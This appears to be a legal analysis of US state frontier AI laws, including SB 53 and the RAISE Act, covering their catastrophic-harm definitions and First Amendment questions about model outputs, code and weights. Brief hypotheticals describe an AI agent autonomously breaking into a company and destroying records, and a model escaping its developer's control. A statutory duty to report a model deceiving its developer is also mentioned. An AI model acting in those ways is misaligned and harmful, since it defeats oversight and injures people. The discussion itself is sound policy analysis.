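*An autonomous cyberattack that costs $1.2 billion.* An AI agent, told only to make money, breaks into a logistics company and destroys its records. This is the clearest of the six cases, and the deciding element is the absence of meaningful human oversight. If a human operator had approved each step, the attack would fall outside the second entry on the list. Wiped data is a loss of property, but lost sales and staff overtime may not be. If they don't count and make up $300 million of the total, the remaining $900 million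 is below the threshold. An attack that spreads from one release to many companies would probably be a single incident, but a dozen separate attacks over a year probably would not.

If a model invents a report that a large bank has failed, and investors sell and take $40 billion off share prices, none of that loss counts under the equity clause. Publishing a false story is also not on the list. A prosecutor might allege theft by false pretense if the model had spread the story on its own to profit from the fall, but the investors' losses on their shares would still not count.

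If 60 people in different places killed themselves over two years after long exchanges with the same model, the toll would exceed 50, but there would be no single incident. Lawyers for the families might argue that the incident was one faulty update that made the model encourage despair. The text makes this argument difficult because the model must do something on the list during the incident, and releasing an update is an act of the company. Encouraging suicide isn't on the list either.

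SB 1047 might have led to a different result. It had no single-incident rule, and it covered any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The Attorney General could have argued that 60 such deaths were "mass casualties", and a court would then have had to read the conversations. The same argument would have failed under the original RAISE Act, which set a minimum of 100 people.

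A hiring model that rejects 10,000 applicants because of their race would fall outside the definition, mainly because of the type of harm. Nobody is killed or seriously injured, and a job that a person never had is hard to describe as that person's property. The loss would probably be too small anyway, since a year's pay of $60,000 for each applicant would total $600 million. Discrimination is also missing from the list.

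The Legal Examiner cites a lawsuit alleging that Meta used AI to choose employees for layoffs and that the software disproportionately picked people who had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. Because of the exclusion, Illinois's incident-reporting duty does not apply even if the plaintiffs prove all of this, so they must rely on employment law.

Suppose an activist uses a model to write thousands of inflammatory posts, and the campaign ends in a riot in which a crowd attacks a government building and 55 people are seriously injured. The event meets the casualty threshold and the single-incident rule, so only the list excludes it from the definition. Persuasion is not on the list, and a human was directing the model.

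The result is less certain if the model ran the campaign without supervision. Unlike SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, the final SB 53 does not expressly cover soliciting, aiding or abetting a crime. But California treats a person who advises and encourages an assault as guilty of the assault itself, so a lawyer could argue that the model's posts "would constitute" assault if a human had written them with the necessary intent. A court would probably reject that argument because of the free-speech problems, but a drafter could prevent it by limiting the entry to crimes that the model carries out directly. If the model had escaped its developer's control before it began posting, the third entry could apply even without this argument.

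### How a definition can fail

SB 1047 ended its list of harms with "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the rest. Clauses like this can undo a careful list, because "public safety" is vague enough for a politician to apply it to vaccine rumors or protest slogans.

Readers of *Guide to SB 1047*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, argued about this risk while the bill was pending. One imagined Governor Newsom demanding that the Attorney General use the bill to shut down Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over political posts. Another replied that the bill was very specific about catastrophe, citing weapons of mass destruction, $500 million in damage and mass casualties. The reply left out the definition's catch-all, which would have been the most useful part for a governor making such a demand.

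The reply was still probably right about the outcome. Courts tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and offensive posts are not comparable to a nerve-gas attack. But a developer has to decide what to do long before a court rules. If it is unsure whether the definition covers political persuasion, the safe course is to make the model refuse more political questions. The state would then have restricted speech without bringing a case.

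A serious argument for a catch-all is that nobody can list every disaster in advance. SB 53 has such a gap. If a model gives a saboteur expert help in blowing up a dam with ordinary explosives, thousands could die, but the weapon is not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and the attack is carried out by the saboteur rather than the model. SB 1047's last clause would have covered this. A better remedy is to add attacks with conventional explosives to the list, which closes the gap without opening the definition to arguments about rumors.

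Someone has to notice such gaps. California's yearly review of definitions will not necessarily reveal them, because it concerns only which models and companies the act covers. New York and Illinois ask their agencies for periodic reports recommending updates to the whole law, which could include its list of harms. New York's office may also write rules to implement the act. A rule could usefully explain "serious injury" or broaden its meaning, so the office would need some of the same care as the legislature.

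A list can also be open-ended without a catch-all. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered whole criminal codes, limited only by the mental state a crime requires, so their definitions could expand as legislatures created new crimes. If California had later made it a crime to distribute a deceptive election video, that offense would have become a possible route to "critical harm" without any amendment to the AI law. The final SB 53 names four long-established crimes, which makes such expansion much less likely.

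The statutory thresholds for deaths and damage create another problem. Read literally, they require a developer to forecast before release whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55, or cause $900 million or $1.1 billion in damage, and no developer can do that. In practice, the safety framework eases the problem because the company sets its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Testing whether a model helps a novice grow a virus is far easier than predicting how many people the virus would kill. The statutory numbers then serve mainly as a guide to the scale of disaster the company should consider.

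The numerical thresholds matter more after an event. A company may need months to learn what a cyberattack cost, far longer than any of the three laws' reporting deadlines allows. New York and Illinois reduce this problem by starting the reporting period when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The threshold matters less for loss of control than for weapons and cyberattacks, because all three laws require a report when loss of control over a model injures even one person.

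An exact number of casualties at least gives officials and companies something to measure. SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, so an official could have argued that the term meant ten people, and a company that it meant a thousand.

The 50-casualty threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the public record does not explain it. The committee's September analysis lists many ways amendments had narrowed SB 53 since July but omits that halving the threshold had widened the bill. New York then lowered its own threshold when Hochul's rewrite adopted the California text. Route Fifty describes that text as weaker than the New York bill it replaced. This is fair about the duties it imposes, but the California text covers smaller disasters.

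Inflation will widen the laws further over time. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year from 2026. SB 53 has no such clause, so its $1 billion threshold will fall slightly in real terms each year unless the legislature changes it.

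## Handling dangerous answers, which are still information

Expert help with a weapon is the part of the catastrophic-risk definition that most clearly covers a chatbot's words. Whether the First Amendment prevents a state from regulating that help depends partly on whether anyone has a right to make or receive a model's answers, and partly on whether weapons instructions belong to one of the few kinds of speech that a state may punish.

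### Whose speech an answer might be

The developer might be the speaker, because it chose the training data and taught the model to answer some questions and refuse others. The user might be the speaker if the model is a writing tool like a word processor. Or the speech right might belong to the reader, whoever or whatever produced the words.

Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous models, but in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) they expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to create. They don't expect courts to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate political spending because corporations are associations of people, which a model is not. Mark and Scher doubt it matters that someone who prompts an image generator has less control over the result than a painter does, since the user still meant to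 express something. They think protection could weaken, though, as models act more independently.

The tool theory doesn't fit the weapons case very well. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent is reading rather than trying to say something, so the reader's right matters more here.

The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it struck down a law under which the post office held foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American addressees, not those of the foreign senders. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Mark and Scher cite, points out that the First Amendment covers the speech of foreign propagandists and dead authors because living readers benefit from it. Mark and Scher call the reader's right perhaps the most compelling argument for protecting outputs, but they say somebody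 must still have intended to communicate, since the crash of a falling tree does not become speech just because someone hears it.

Opponents of protection build on that limit. Peter Salib, another law professor, rejects protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argues that outputs lack human intent and expressive purpose because a model generates them by applying statistical methods to its training data. It adds that copyright law already denies protection to work with no human author. This comparison is weaker than it looks because copyright exists to reward authors, whereas the First Amendment also protects readers, who may value a text that no human wrote.

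Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, both because precedent supports that view and because the alternative would let government decide which outputs an AI may give. If outputs were not speech at all, a state might be able to ban chatbots from criticizing its governor and defend the ban as ordinary product regulation. Few judges will want to endorse that, which is probably the best reason to expect courts to give AI output at least some protection.

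### What courts have said so far

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young men it could not sell to. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011. Conway replied that the comparison did not help unless the company showed how the two were alike, and that it had not explained "why words strung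 together by an LLM are speech."

Conway also relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the judgment to the model. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), calls this reliance misplaced and Conway's approach to speech too narrow. The criticism seems fair, since Barrett was discussing the removal of other people's posts and did not answer her own question. A commentary from AEI takes a similar view of the outcome, arguing that the central question in the suit is whether a chatbot's words caused harm, even though Garcia presented it as a defective-product case.

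The parties also disagreed about a 1983 appeals court remark that Blackie, a talking cat whose owners exhibited him for money, had no right to free speech. Garcia said the company was likewise attributing speech to a non-person, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, and the company called the precedent "misplaced." Conway cited the case only to say that the chatbot itself has no constitutional rights, which leaves the users' rights unaffected.

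*Garcia* is a weak precedent because a single trial judge declined to decide a question early, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. Another part of the order may be more useful to drafters. In it, Judge Conway let the product-liability claims proceed to the extent they arose from the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not from the ideas its characters expressed. Under that distinction, a rule about how a company builds and tests a model is safer than a rule about the ideas the model expresses.

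Later rulings have addressed the question only indirectly. A federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting which posts will interest a user are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. That case concerned the delivery of other people's posts to children, so it offers little guidance on text that a model composes. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. Defamation claims are hard to reconcile with the view that a model's output is nobody's speech, because the plaintiff must show that the defendant published a statement. But they do not establish that the First Amendment protects the output, since courts have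 long allowed liability for defamation.

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, come closer to the weapons problem. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* describes a complaint alleging that the accused student, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the area around the student union was busiest. The complaint argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has told the court the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

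Florida has also sued OpenAI and is conducting a separate criminal investigation. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports more than 20 suits against the company over harms allegedly linked to ChatGPT. One of those suits may well produce the ruling that *Garcia* did not.

Until then, a drafter should assume that the First Amendment protects outputs. A statute that survives on that assumption will also survive if courts decide otherwise, but one that depends on outputs not being speech could fail completely.

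### Which exceptions would cover weapons instructions

The First Amendment has no general exception for dangerous information. In 2010 the Supreme Court refused to add videos of animal cruelty to the list of unprotected speech, and it said courts may not create exceptions by weighing the value of speech against the harm it does. A state that banned weapons instructions would have to show that they fall within an existing exception or that the ban survives strict scrutiny.

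**Incitement** is the best-known exception but the least helpful. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A technical answer usually contains no advocacy. Someone who starts building a biological weapon after reading one may also need months to finish, so it would be hard to call the lawless action imminent.

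**Speech that is part of a crime** fits better because it does not require urgency. The leading case, from 1949, concerned ice peddlers in Kansas City who picketed a supplier to make it agree not to sell to non-union competitors. Missouri law forbade such an agreement, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect picketing to bring one about. The same principle lets states prosecute people for soliciting a murder or talking an accomplice through a burglary.

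Intent is hard to establish when a model gives a dangerous answer. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration only after reading it to cover people who purposely solicit or assist specific unlawful acts. In 1999, Congress set a similar limit when it made it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction. The teacher must intend the lesson to serve a violent federal crime, or know that the particular student intends to use it for one. A developer whose model answers millions of strangers will rarely have that intent or knowledge about any one of them, and criminal law does not recognize the model as having a mental state.

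*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* is the closest case on the facts. Paladin sold *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled son. Perry murdered them and the boy's nurse, following many of the book's instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin because the book was not incitement. In 1997 a federal appeals court reversed, holding that a person who intentionally helps a murderer does not gain First Amendment protection merely because the help comes in a book. Paladin later settled.

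The court did not require imminence, which helps a state that wants to regulate instructions. A chatbot also resembles an accomplice more than a book does, because it can answer follow-up questions and correct a particular reader's mistakes. But Paladin had conceded, in order to get an early ruling, that it intended criminals to use the manual. AI developers make no such concession, and a company that trains its model to refuse such requests has good evidence of the opposite intent. The judges also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability based only on foreseeing or knowing that someone could misuse information. Their decision binds federal courts only in a few mid-Atlantic states, none of which has passed a frontier AI law.

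The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the US government had designated a terrorist organization, how to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully. A federal statute forbade giving such groups "expert advice or assistance." The Supreme Court accepted that the statute regulated speech because of its content, since it let the plaintiffs share general knowledge but not specialized skills, and applied a demanding standard. It still upheld the ban as applied to them, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that even peaceful training could free a group's resources for violence and give it legitimacy.

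*Holder* is encouraging for the drafters of SB 53, whose weapons entry draws a similar line around expert-level help. If Congress may forbid lessons in international law, it can presumably forbid lessons in making nerve agents. But the majority stressed that the statute covered only speech directed to, or coordinated with, groups the speaker knew to be terrorist, and left people free to say what they liked on their own. A model's answer to an anonymous user involves no knowing coordination with anyone. The Court also deferred to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs and national security, and a state legislature can't count on the same deference.

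None of these exceptions reliably covers a developer whose model helps a stranger. An outright ban might still pass strict scrutiny, because few interests are more compelling than preventing a chemical or biological attack. The dispute would be over tailoring, because the state would have to show that no narrower rule would work, and vaccine researchers and chemical-safety engineers ask some of the same questions as a poisoner.

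### How drafting lowers the risk

SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it does not forbid any answer, even one that gives a user a usable weapons protocol. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A court would therefore review a duty to plan and report, which raises its own compelled-speech problem, but a milder one than a ban on information.

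The exclusion for information already available outside AI models removes the part of the weapons entry that would be hardest to defend. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name from a report in the sheriff's pressroom. The Supreme Court overturned the damages against it, partly because the government had already released the name and partly because Florida punished the mass media but not a neighbor who spread the same fact. A statute would invite the same criticism if it treated a paragraph as a catastrophic risk on a chatbot but as ordinary reading in a library. The exclusion also keeps much of basic chemistry and biology out of the definition.

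OpenAI has used the same reasoning in its public defense in the Florida State case. Legal Reader quotes a spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT gave factual responses with information available "broadly across public sources on the internet." SB 53 does not govern that lawsuit, but the exclusion would let a developer make a similar argument about its duties under the act.

A drawback of the exclusion is that someone has to compare the model's words with public sources and decide whether they are similar enough. A prosecutor and a jury would do this under a ban, but under SB 53 the developer does it first, while testing the model, so officials are less directly involved in judging the text. The exclusion also protects published facts better than it protects the kind of guidance that worried the committee's staff. Good textbooks guide their readers too, so a challenger could argue that the state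 objects to explanation itself. The best responses to that argument are the term "expert-level" and the casualty threshold, which limit the entry to explanations that could contribute to a catastrophe.

The high threshold also makes the state's interest easier to prove. The Florida State gunman killed two people with a handgun, so the shooting falls well outside the weapons entry, and officials applying SB 53 would have no reason to examine what ChatGPT told him. A lower threshold would lead them to examine many more conversations, with a weaker justification each time.

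The weapons entry is also viewpoint-neutral. It applies equally to a religious extremist, an eco-terrorist and a chemistry student with no political motive. It does not cover a model that praises a past attack or argues for nuclear war, because neither answer gives technical help. The entry is still content-based, as *Holder* suggests, because whether it applies depends on what the model said, but a court would have little reason to suspect the state of suppressing an opinion.

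### Whether managing a risk means refusing to answer

A critic can say that this careful wording changes little. A company that finds its model can help a novice make a weapon must follow whatever its framework promises, and the obvious promise is to make the model refuse. The penalties also encourage overblocking, because a large developer can owe a penalty for breaking its framework by blocking too little, but not for blocking a toxicologist's legitimate question.

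In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Obscenity had no constitutional protection, but the Court reasoned that a seller who feared prosecution would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to many lawful ones. An AI developer facing similar liability cannot inspect every answer in advance, so it may train its model to refuse whole subjects.

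SB 53 leaves the choice of method to the company, and refusal is only one method. The committee's analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT on chatbots and pathogens that led to three recommendations: outside evaluation before release, removal of harmful material from training data, and stricter screening of DNA orders. None of these requires a model to refuse a question, although removing training data affects what it can say. A company could also give verified researchers fuller answers than it gives anonymous users. Unlike the Los Angeles bookseller, a developer that follows its framework and reports honestly is not liable under the act for a bad answer that gets through.

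Supporters also point out that leading developers managed these risks before any law required it. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the state did not cause the refusals. But Anthropic also warned in its letter that without the law, companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programs. These two arguments conflict, because a law that stops companies from relaxing their safeguards must keep in place some refusals that they would otherwise have dropped. A company may still loosen its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

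The reply therefore rebuts the claim that SB 53 is a disguised ban, but not the claim that the law affects what models say. The same reply would have been much weaker for SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, because under those bills a model's tendency to answer dangerous questions could have helped make its release unlawful.

A drafter could strengthen the reply by stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to refuse any particular question, and that an answer alone is not evidence of a violation. The second statement needs an exception for a developer that promised in its framework to block that kind of answer, because otherwise the Attorney General could not enforce that promise.

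## Regulating training, code and model weights

A state can avoid some of the constitutional problems with regulating dangerous answers by regulating what a developer does before releasing a model. This includes the training run, the safety tests, the storage of the weights and the company's own use of the unreleased model, and an inspector can check most of these without judging what the model tells the public. Many of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply at this stage. But a model consists of code and numbers, and programmers have argued since the 1990s that code is speech. If that is true of models, a rule on development can raise the same constitutional questions as a rule on answers.

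### Why the duties attach to development

Some of the catastrophes on the statutory list could happen without a public release, through theft of the weights or a model's escape during testing. A law that covered only answers to customers would miss them. A developer that finds a danger before release can also still fix the model or keep it private, but nobody can recall the weights once many people have downloaded them.

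Duties on development also fall on the safer side of the line *Garcia* drew between an app's design and the ideas its characters express. But development is only a proxy for harm, and a fraud ring or careless hospital that misuses a finished model has no duties under either act.

### The encryption cases

Programmers write **source code**, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into **object code**, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export encryption software in either form, and it counted posting the software on the internet as an export.

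Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in a program that filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition, and he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a two-to-one majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was concerned only with what the code did, but she replied that some "direct functionality" did not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

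Her holding was narrow. It depended on licensing officials having almost unlimited discretion and on applicants having no right to challenge a refusal in court. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive and gave no opinion on object code, which Snuffle did not involve. Judge Nelson, in dissent, called encryption source code a building tool. He pointed out that most people who seek it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing the code.

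Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, but it is not binding precedent because Chief Judge Hug withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. According to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and the trial judge ended it in 2003 by ruling that Bernstein lacked standing. A company challenging SB 53 in a California federal court could therefore quote *Bernstein* only for its reasoning.

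Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs fell under export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but an electronic copy might require one.

The Sixth Circuit ruled for Junger in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts consider what the code does only at the next step, when they apply **intermediate scrutiny**. This test comes from the draft-card case and requires the government to show that its rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and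 does not burden much more speech than necessary. Martin did not decide whether the export rules passed, because the government had just amended them. *Junger* still binds federal trial courts in four states, including Michigan, where legislators have introduced a frontier AI bill.

### From encryption to DVDs and printable guns

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, began to circulate online. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about it on his website and posted the program in both source and object code. He said that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. The studios sued him under a 1998 copyright statute that forbids trafficking in tools for circumventing such protections.

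In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code can be speech and accepted that experts can read even object code, but it upheld an order forbidding him to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. The judges reasoned that a recipe produces nothing until a cook reads it and acts, whereas anyone can run a program with a click, without understanding it. The statute applied to DeCSS only because the program could unlock a DVD, just as a ban on skeleton keys would apply to a key with a slogan on it. The court therefore treated the order as content-neutral and held that it passed intermediate scrutiny. *Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, where a challenge to the RAISE Act would probably begin.

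The newest appellate decision gives programmers less protection. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making plastic pistols and gun parts on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents who are not licensed gun manufacturers, and the company sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), Judge Krause held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

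Under Krause's ruling, the person challenging a law must show that it burdens an expressive use of code. A court should consider what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score, unlike code, cannot carry out a task by itself. She thought code was more like aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they convey information. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files communicated, or even which of them the statute covered.

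Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that code can qualify as speech. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree with one another, and asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) dates the petition to August 2026. Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond the next month. The Court takes this step before accepting a case, but often declines the case afterward.

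### What the four tests imply for AI

The table shows whether the First Amendment would probably apply at all under each decision. A "yes" does not mean that the developer would win. Corley lost even though the court held that the First Amendment applied.

| | *Bernstein* (withdrawn) | *Junger* | *Corley* | *Defense Distributed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | Specialists use the code to express ideas | It is source code | A person can learn something from it | The challenger shows an expressive use |
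| Published source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with evidence |
| Training run | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, since it instructs a machine | Probably not |
| Weights file | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps, if experts learn from it | Depends on the use |
| Hosted service | Little guidance | Little guidance | Depends on how users treat the answers | Depends on the use |

A researcher who posts training code has nearly the same First Amendment claim as Bernstein. A company that runs the same code privately has a weaker claim, because it is using the code to build a model and nobody outside the company is reading it.

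During a training run, engineers send instructions to thousands of chips. The Second Circuit has held that communication with a computer is never speech, but a developer can still argue that it trains a model in order to produce speech, as a newspaper runs its presses in order to publish. If a state limited training because it disliked the opinions of the resulting models, it could not save the rule by arguing that instructions to chips aren't speech.

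With a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers receive only words, so the dispute over outputs matters more than the code cases. But in 2000 the Second Circuit decided a useful case about a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers had told customers to follow its signals without second-guessing them. The court let the government require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because users obeyed the signals mechanically, without using their own judgment. Someone who asks a chatbot about history usually weighs the answer, but an AI agent that trades or writes to a database on its own is more like the futures program.

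### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. In their account, code is protected because it communicates ideas between people. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses. People don't discuss trillions of weights individually, and even specialists struggle to explain what the weights do. Because the weights instruct a machine, Mark and Scher put them in the same category as object code.

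They also draw a comparison with a skyscraper. Its plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but that does not give its elevator shafts and foundations First Amendment protection. They concede that the comparison is imperfect because a language model's function is itself expressive.

The precedents support this argument less than Mark and Scher suggest. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code because it communicates with machines, but Fletcher left that question open. The Second Circuit in *Corley* was willing to treat object code as speech when one programmer sends it to another. Five months after their paper, Krause gave the argument better support by holding that some code falls outside the First Amendment altogether and putting the burden on the challenger.

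The fact that people can't read weights can't be decisive either. A music file is a long string of numbers that no listener can read, yet a state could not ban files of protest songs. A developer can argue that software turns weights into words just as it turns those numbers into music. But a music file reproduces a performance that somebody has already given, whereas weights contain no finished statement, and their output depends on what the user asks. This makes weights more like an instrument than a recording, which supports Mark and Scher's position.

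But developers also shape the answers by selecting the training data, rewarding some responses over others and giving the model a recognizable manner. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A developer could describe training as a similar kind of editing. xAI has gone further, pleading in its suit against Colorado that an AI model is itself protected expression (Clark, *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More*, 2026).

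The editing argument comes from a pleading, not a ruling, and it is too broad if it covers every rule about weights. A car's designers also make expressive choices, but brake standards don't interfere with them. Similarly, a duty to protect weights from theft leaves all of the developer's editorial choices in place. A rule that made the developer retrain the model to sound less conservative would interfere with those choices directly. Courts may therefore never need to decide whether weights are speech in general, because the answer can depend on the rule being challenged.

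### Publishing an open-weight model

The argument for protection is strongest when a developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, argued that First Amendment coverage should presumptively extend to all speech acts, according to *Encryption Source Code* (2000), a law-journal article. Under that approach, the act of publishing matters as well as the file. A scientist who posts weights beside a paper so that others can check the results offers evidence for a claim. Other researchers can probe the weights with software to learn how the model represents a fact or why it makes a certain mistake. Fletcher relied on a similar use of source code when she observed that cryptographers compile it to test one another's ideas.

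Judge Nelson's objection also applies to model weights, since most people who download them want to run the model. Under Krause's test, it would help a developer to document the scientific uses of its release before suing. A company that posted weights only to sell support services might have trouble meeting the test.

A developer may still lose even if the court agrees that the First Amendment covers its code or weights. In *Corley*, the court thought a ban on posting a program was justified partly because a single posting makes the program available worldwide at once, and Corley had suggested no milder restriction that would prevent that. A state could make the same argument about weights, which nobody can withdraw once copies have spread.

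The comparison with DeCSS works only for some dangers, however. If a state restricted a file because the model could break into power-company networks on its own, it would be regulating a function, as Congress did with DVD locks. If the state feared instead that the model would explain how to make a nerve agent, the function would be explaining something to a person. Intermediate scrutiny would then be harder to justify, and a court might apply strict scrutiny. SB 53 lists both dangers, so a drafter who wanted to restrict open-weight releases would be wise to put them in separate sections. A court could then strike down the section on explanations and leave the one on cyberattacks standing.

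SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid this dispute because neither forbids open-weight release. They require developers' frameworks to address the security of unreleased weights, which protects the weights only for as long as the company wants to keep them secret. The original RAISE Act and SB 1047 would have been more exposed to the dispute, since their bans on releasing unsafe models could have stopped a developer from posting weights. Requiring approval before release raises further prior restraint problems.

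A company's own promises can still lead to a restriction on publishing model weights. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to keep a model's weights private if the model passes a certain test for cyberattack skills, and the developer posts the weights after the model passes. California could seek a penalty for breaking the framework, and the developer might reply that the state was punishing publication. In 1991 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from newspapers that had named a source after promising confidentiality, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone. But the newspapers chose to make their promise, while SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework. The state's best answer is that the act lets the company decide what to promise about releasing weights.

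### Sorting the duties

The next table divides the main duties in California and New York by what they touch.

| Duty | Conduct | Code or weights | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the safety framework | Testing, safeguards and oversight of internal use | Security of unreleased weights | Any promise to block certain answers |
| Publishing the framework and transparency reports | None | None | The company's account of its product and safeguards |
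| Sending the state summaries of internal-use risks | The internal use that the company assesses | None | A confidential report |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Injuries and loss of control | Tampering with or theft of weights | The report, and a model's deception of its developer |
| Avoiding false statements about catastrophic risk | None | None | The company's own statements |
| Protecting whistleblowers (California only) | Retaliation, and the internal reporting channel | None | What employees may disclose |
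| Filing with the state (New York only) | Paying a share of the costs | None | Ownership and contact details |

The middle column has the fewest entries. Neither act requires a company to publish, hand over or rewrite source code, and both entries about weights concern security. A court could uphold these duties without deciding whether Mark and Scher or xAI is right about models.

Both statutes regulate development largely by requiring companies to write about it, so calling them conduct laws describes only part of them. Most of the words they cover are the company's rather than the model's. The main exception is the duty to report a model's deception of its developer. An investigator would have to read what the model told its engineers, but would do so to find out whether monitoring had failed.

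### How neutral the computing threshold is

The computing threshold is the same whether a model is trained on sermons, tax codes or socialist newspapers, and whatever the developer's politics. This makes it about as content-neutral as a legal test can be and gives officials no opportunity to favor one side.

A content-neutral law can still violate the First Amendment. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore that customers were using for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. But the Court distinguished laws that inevitably single out people engaged in expression. Three years earlier, it had struck down such a law, a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 worth that a publication used each year, so only a few of the largest newspapers had to pay. The Court found no sign that Minnesota wanted to censor them, but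 it held the tax invalid because a state that can burden a handful of publishers could use that power to punish them.

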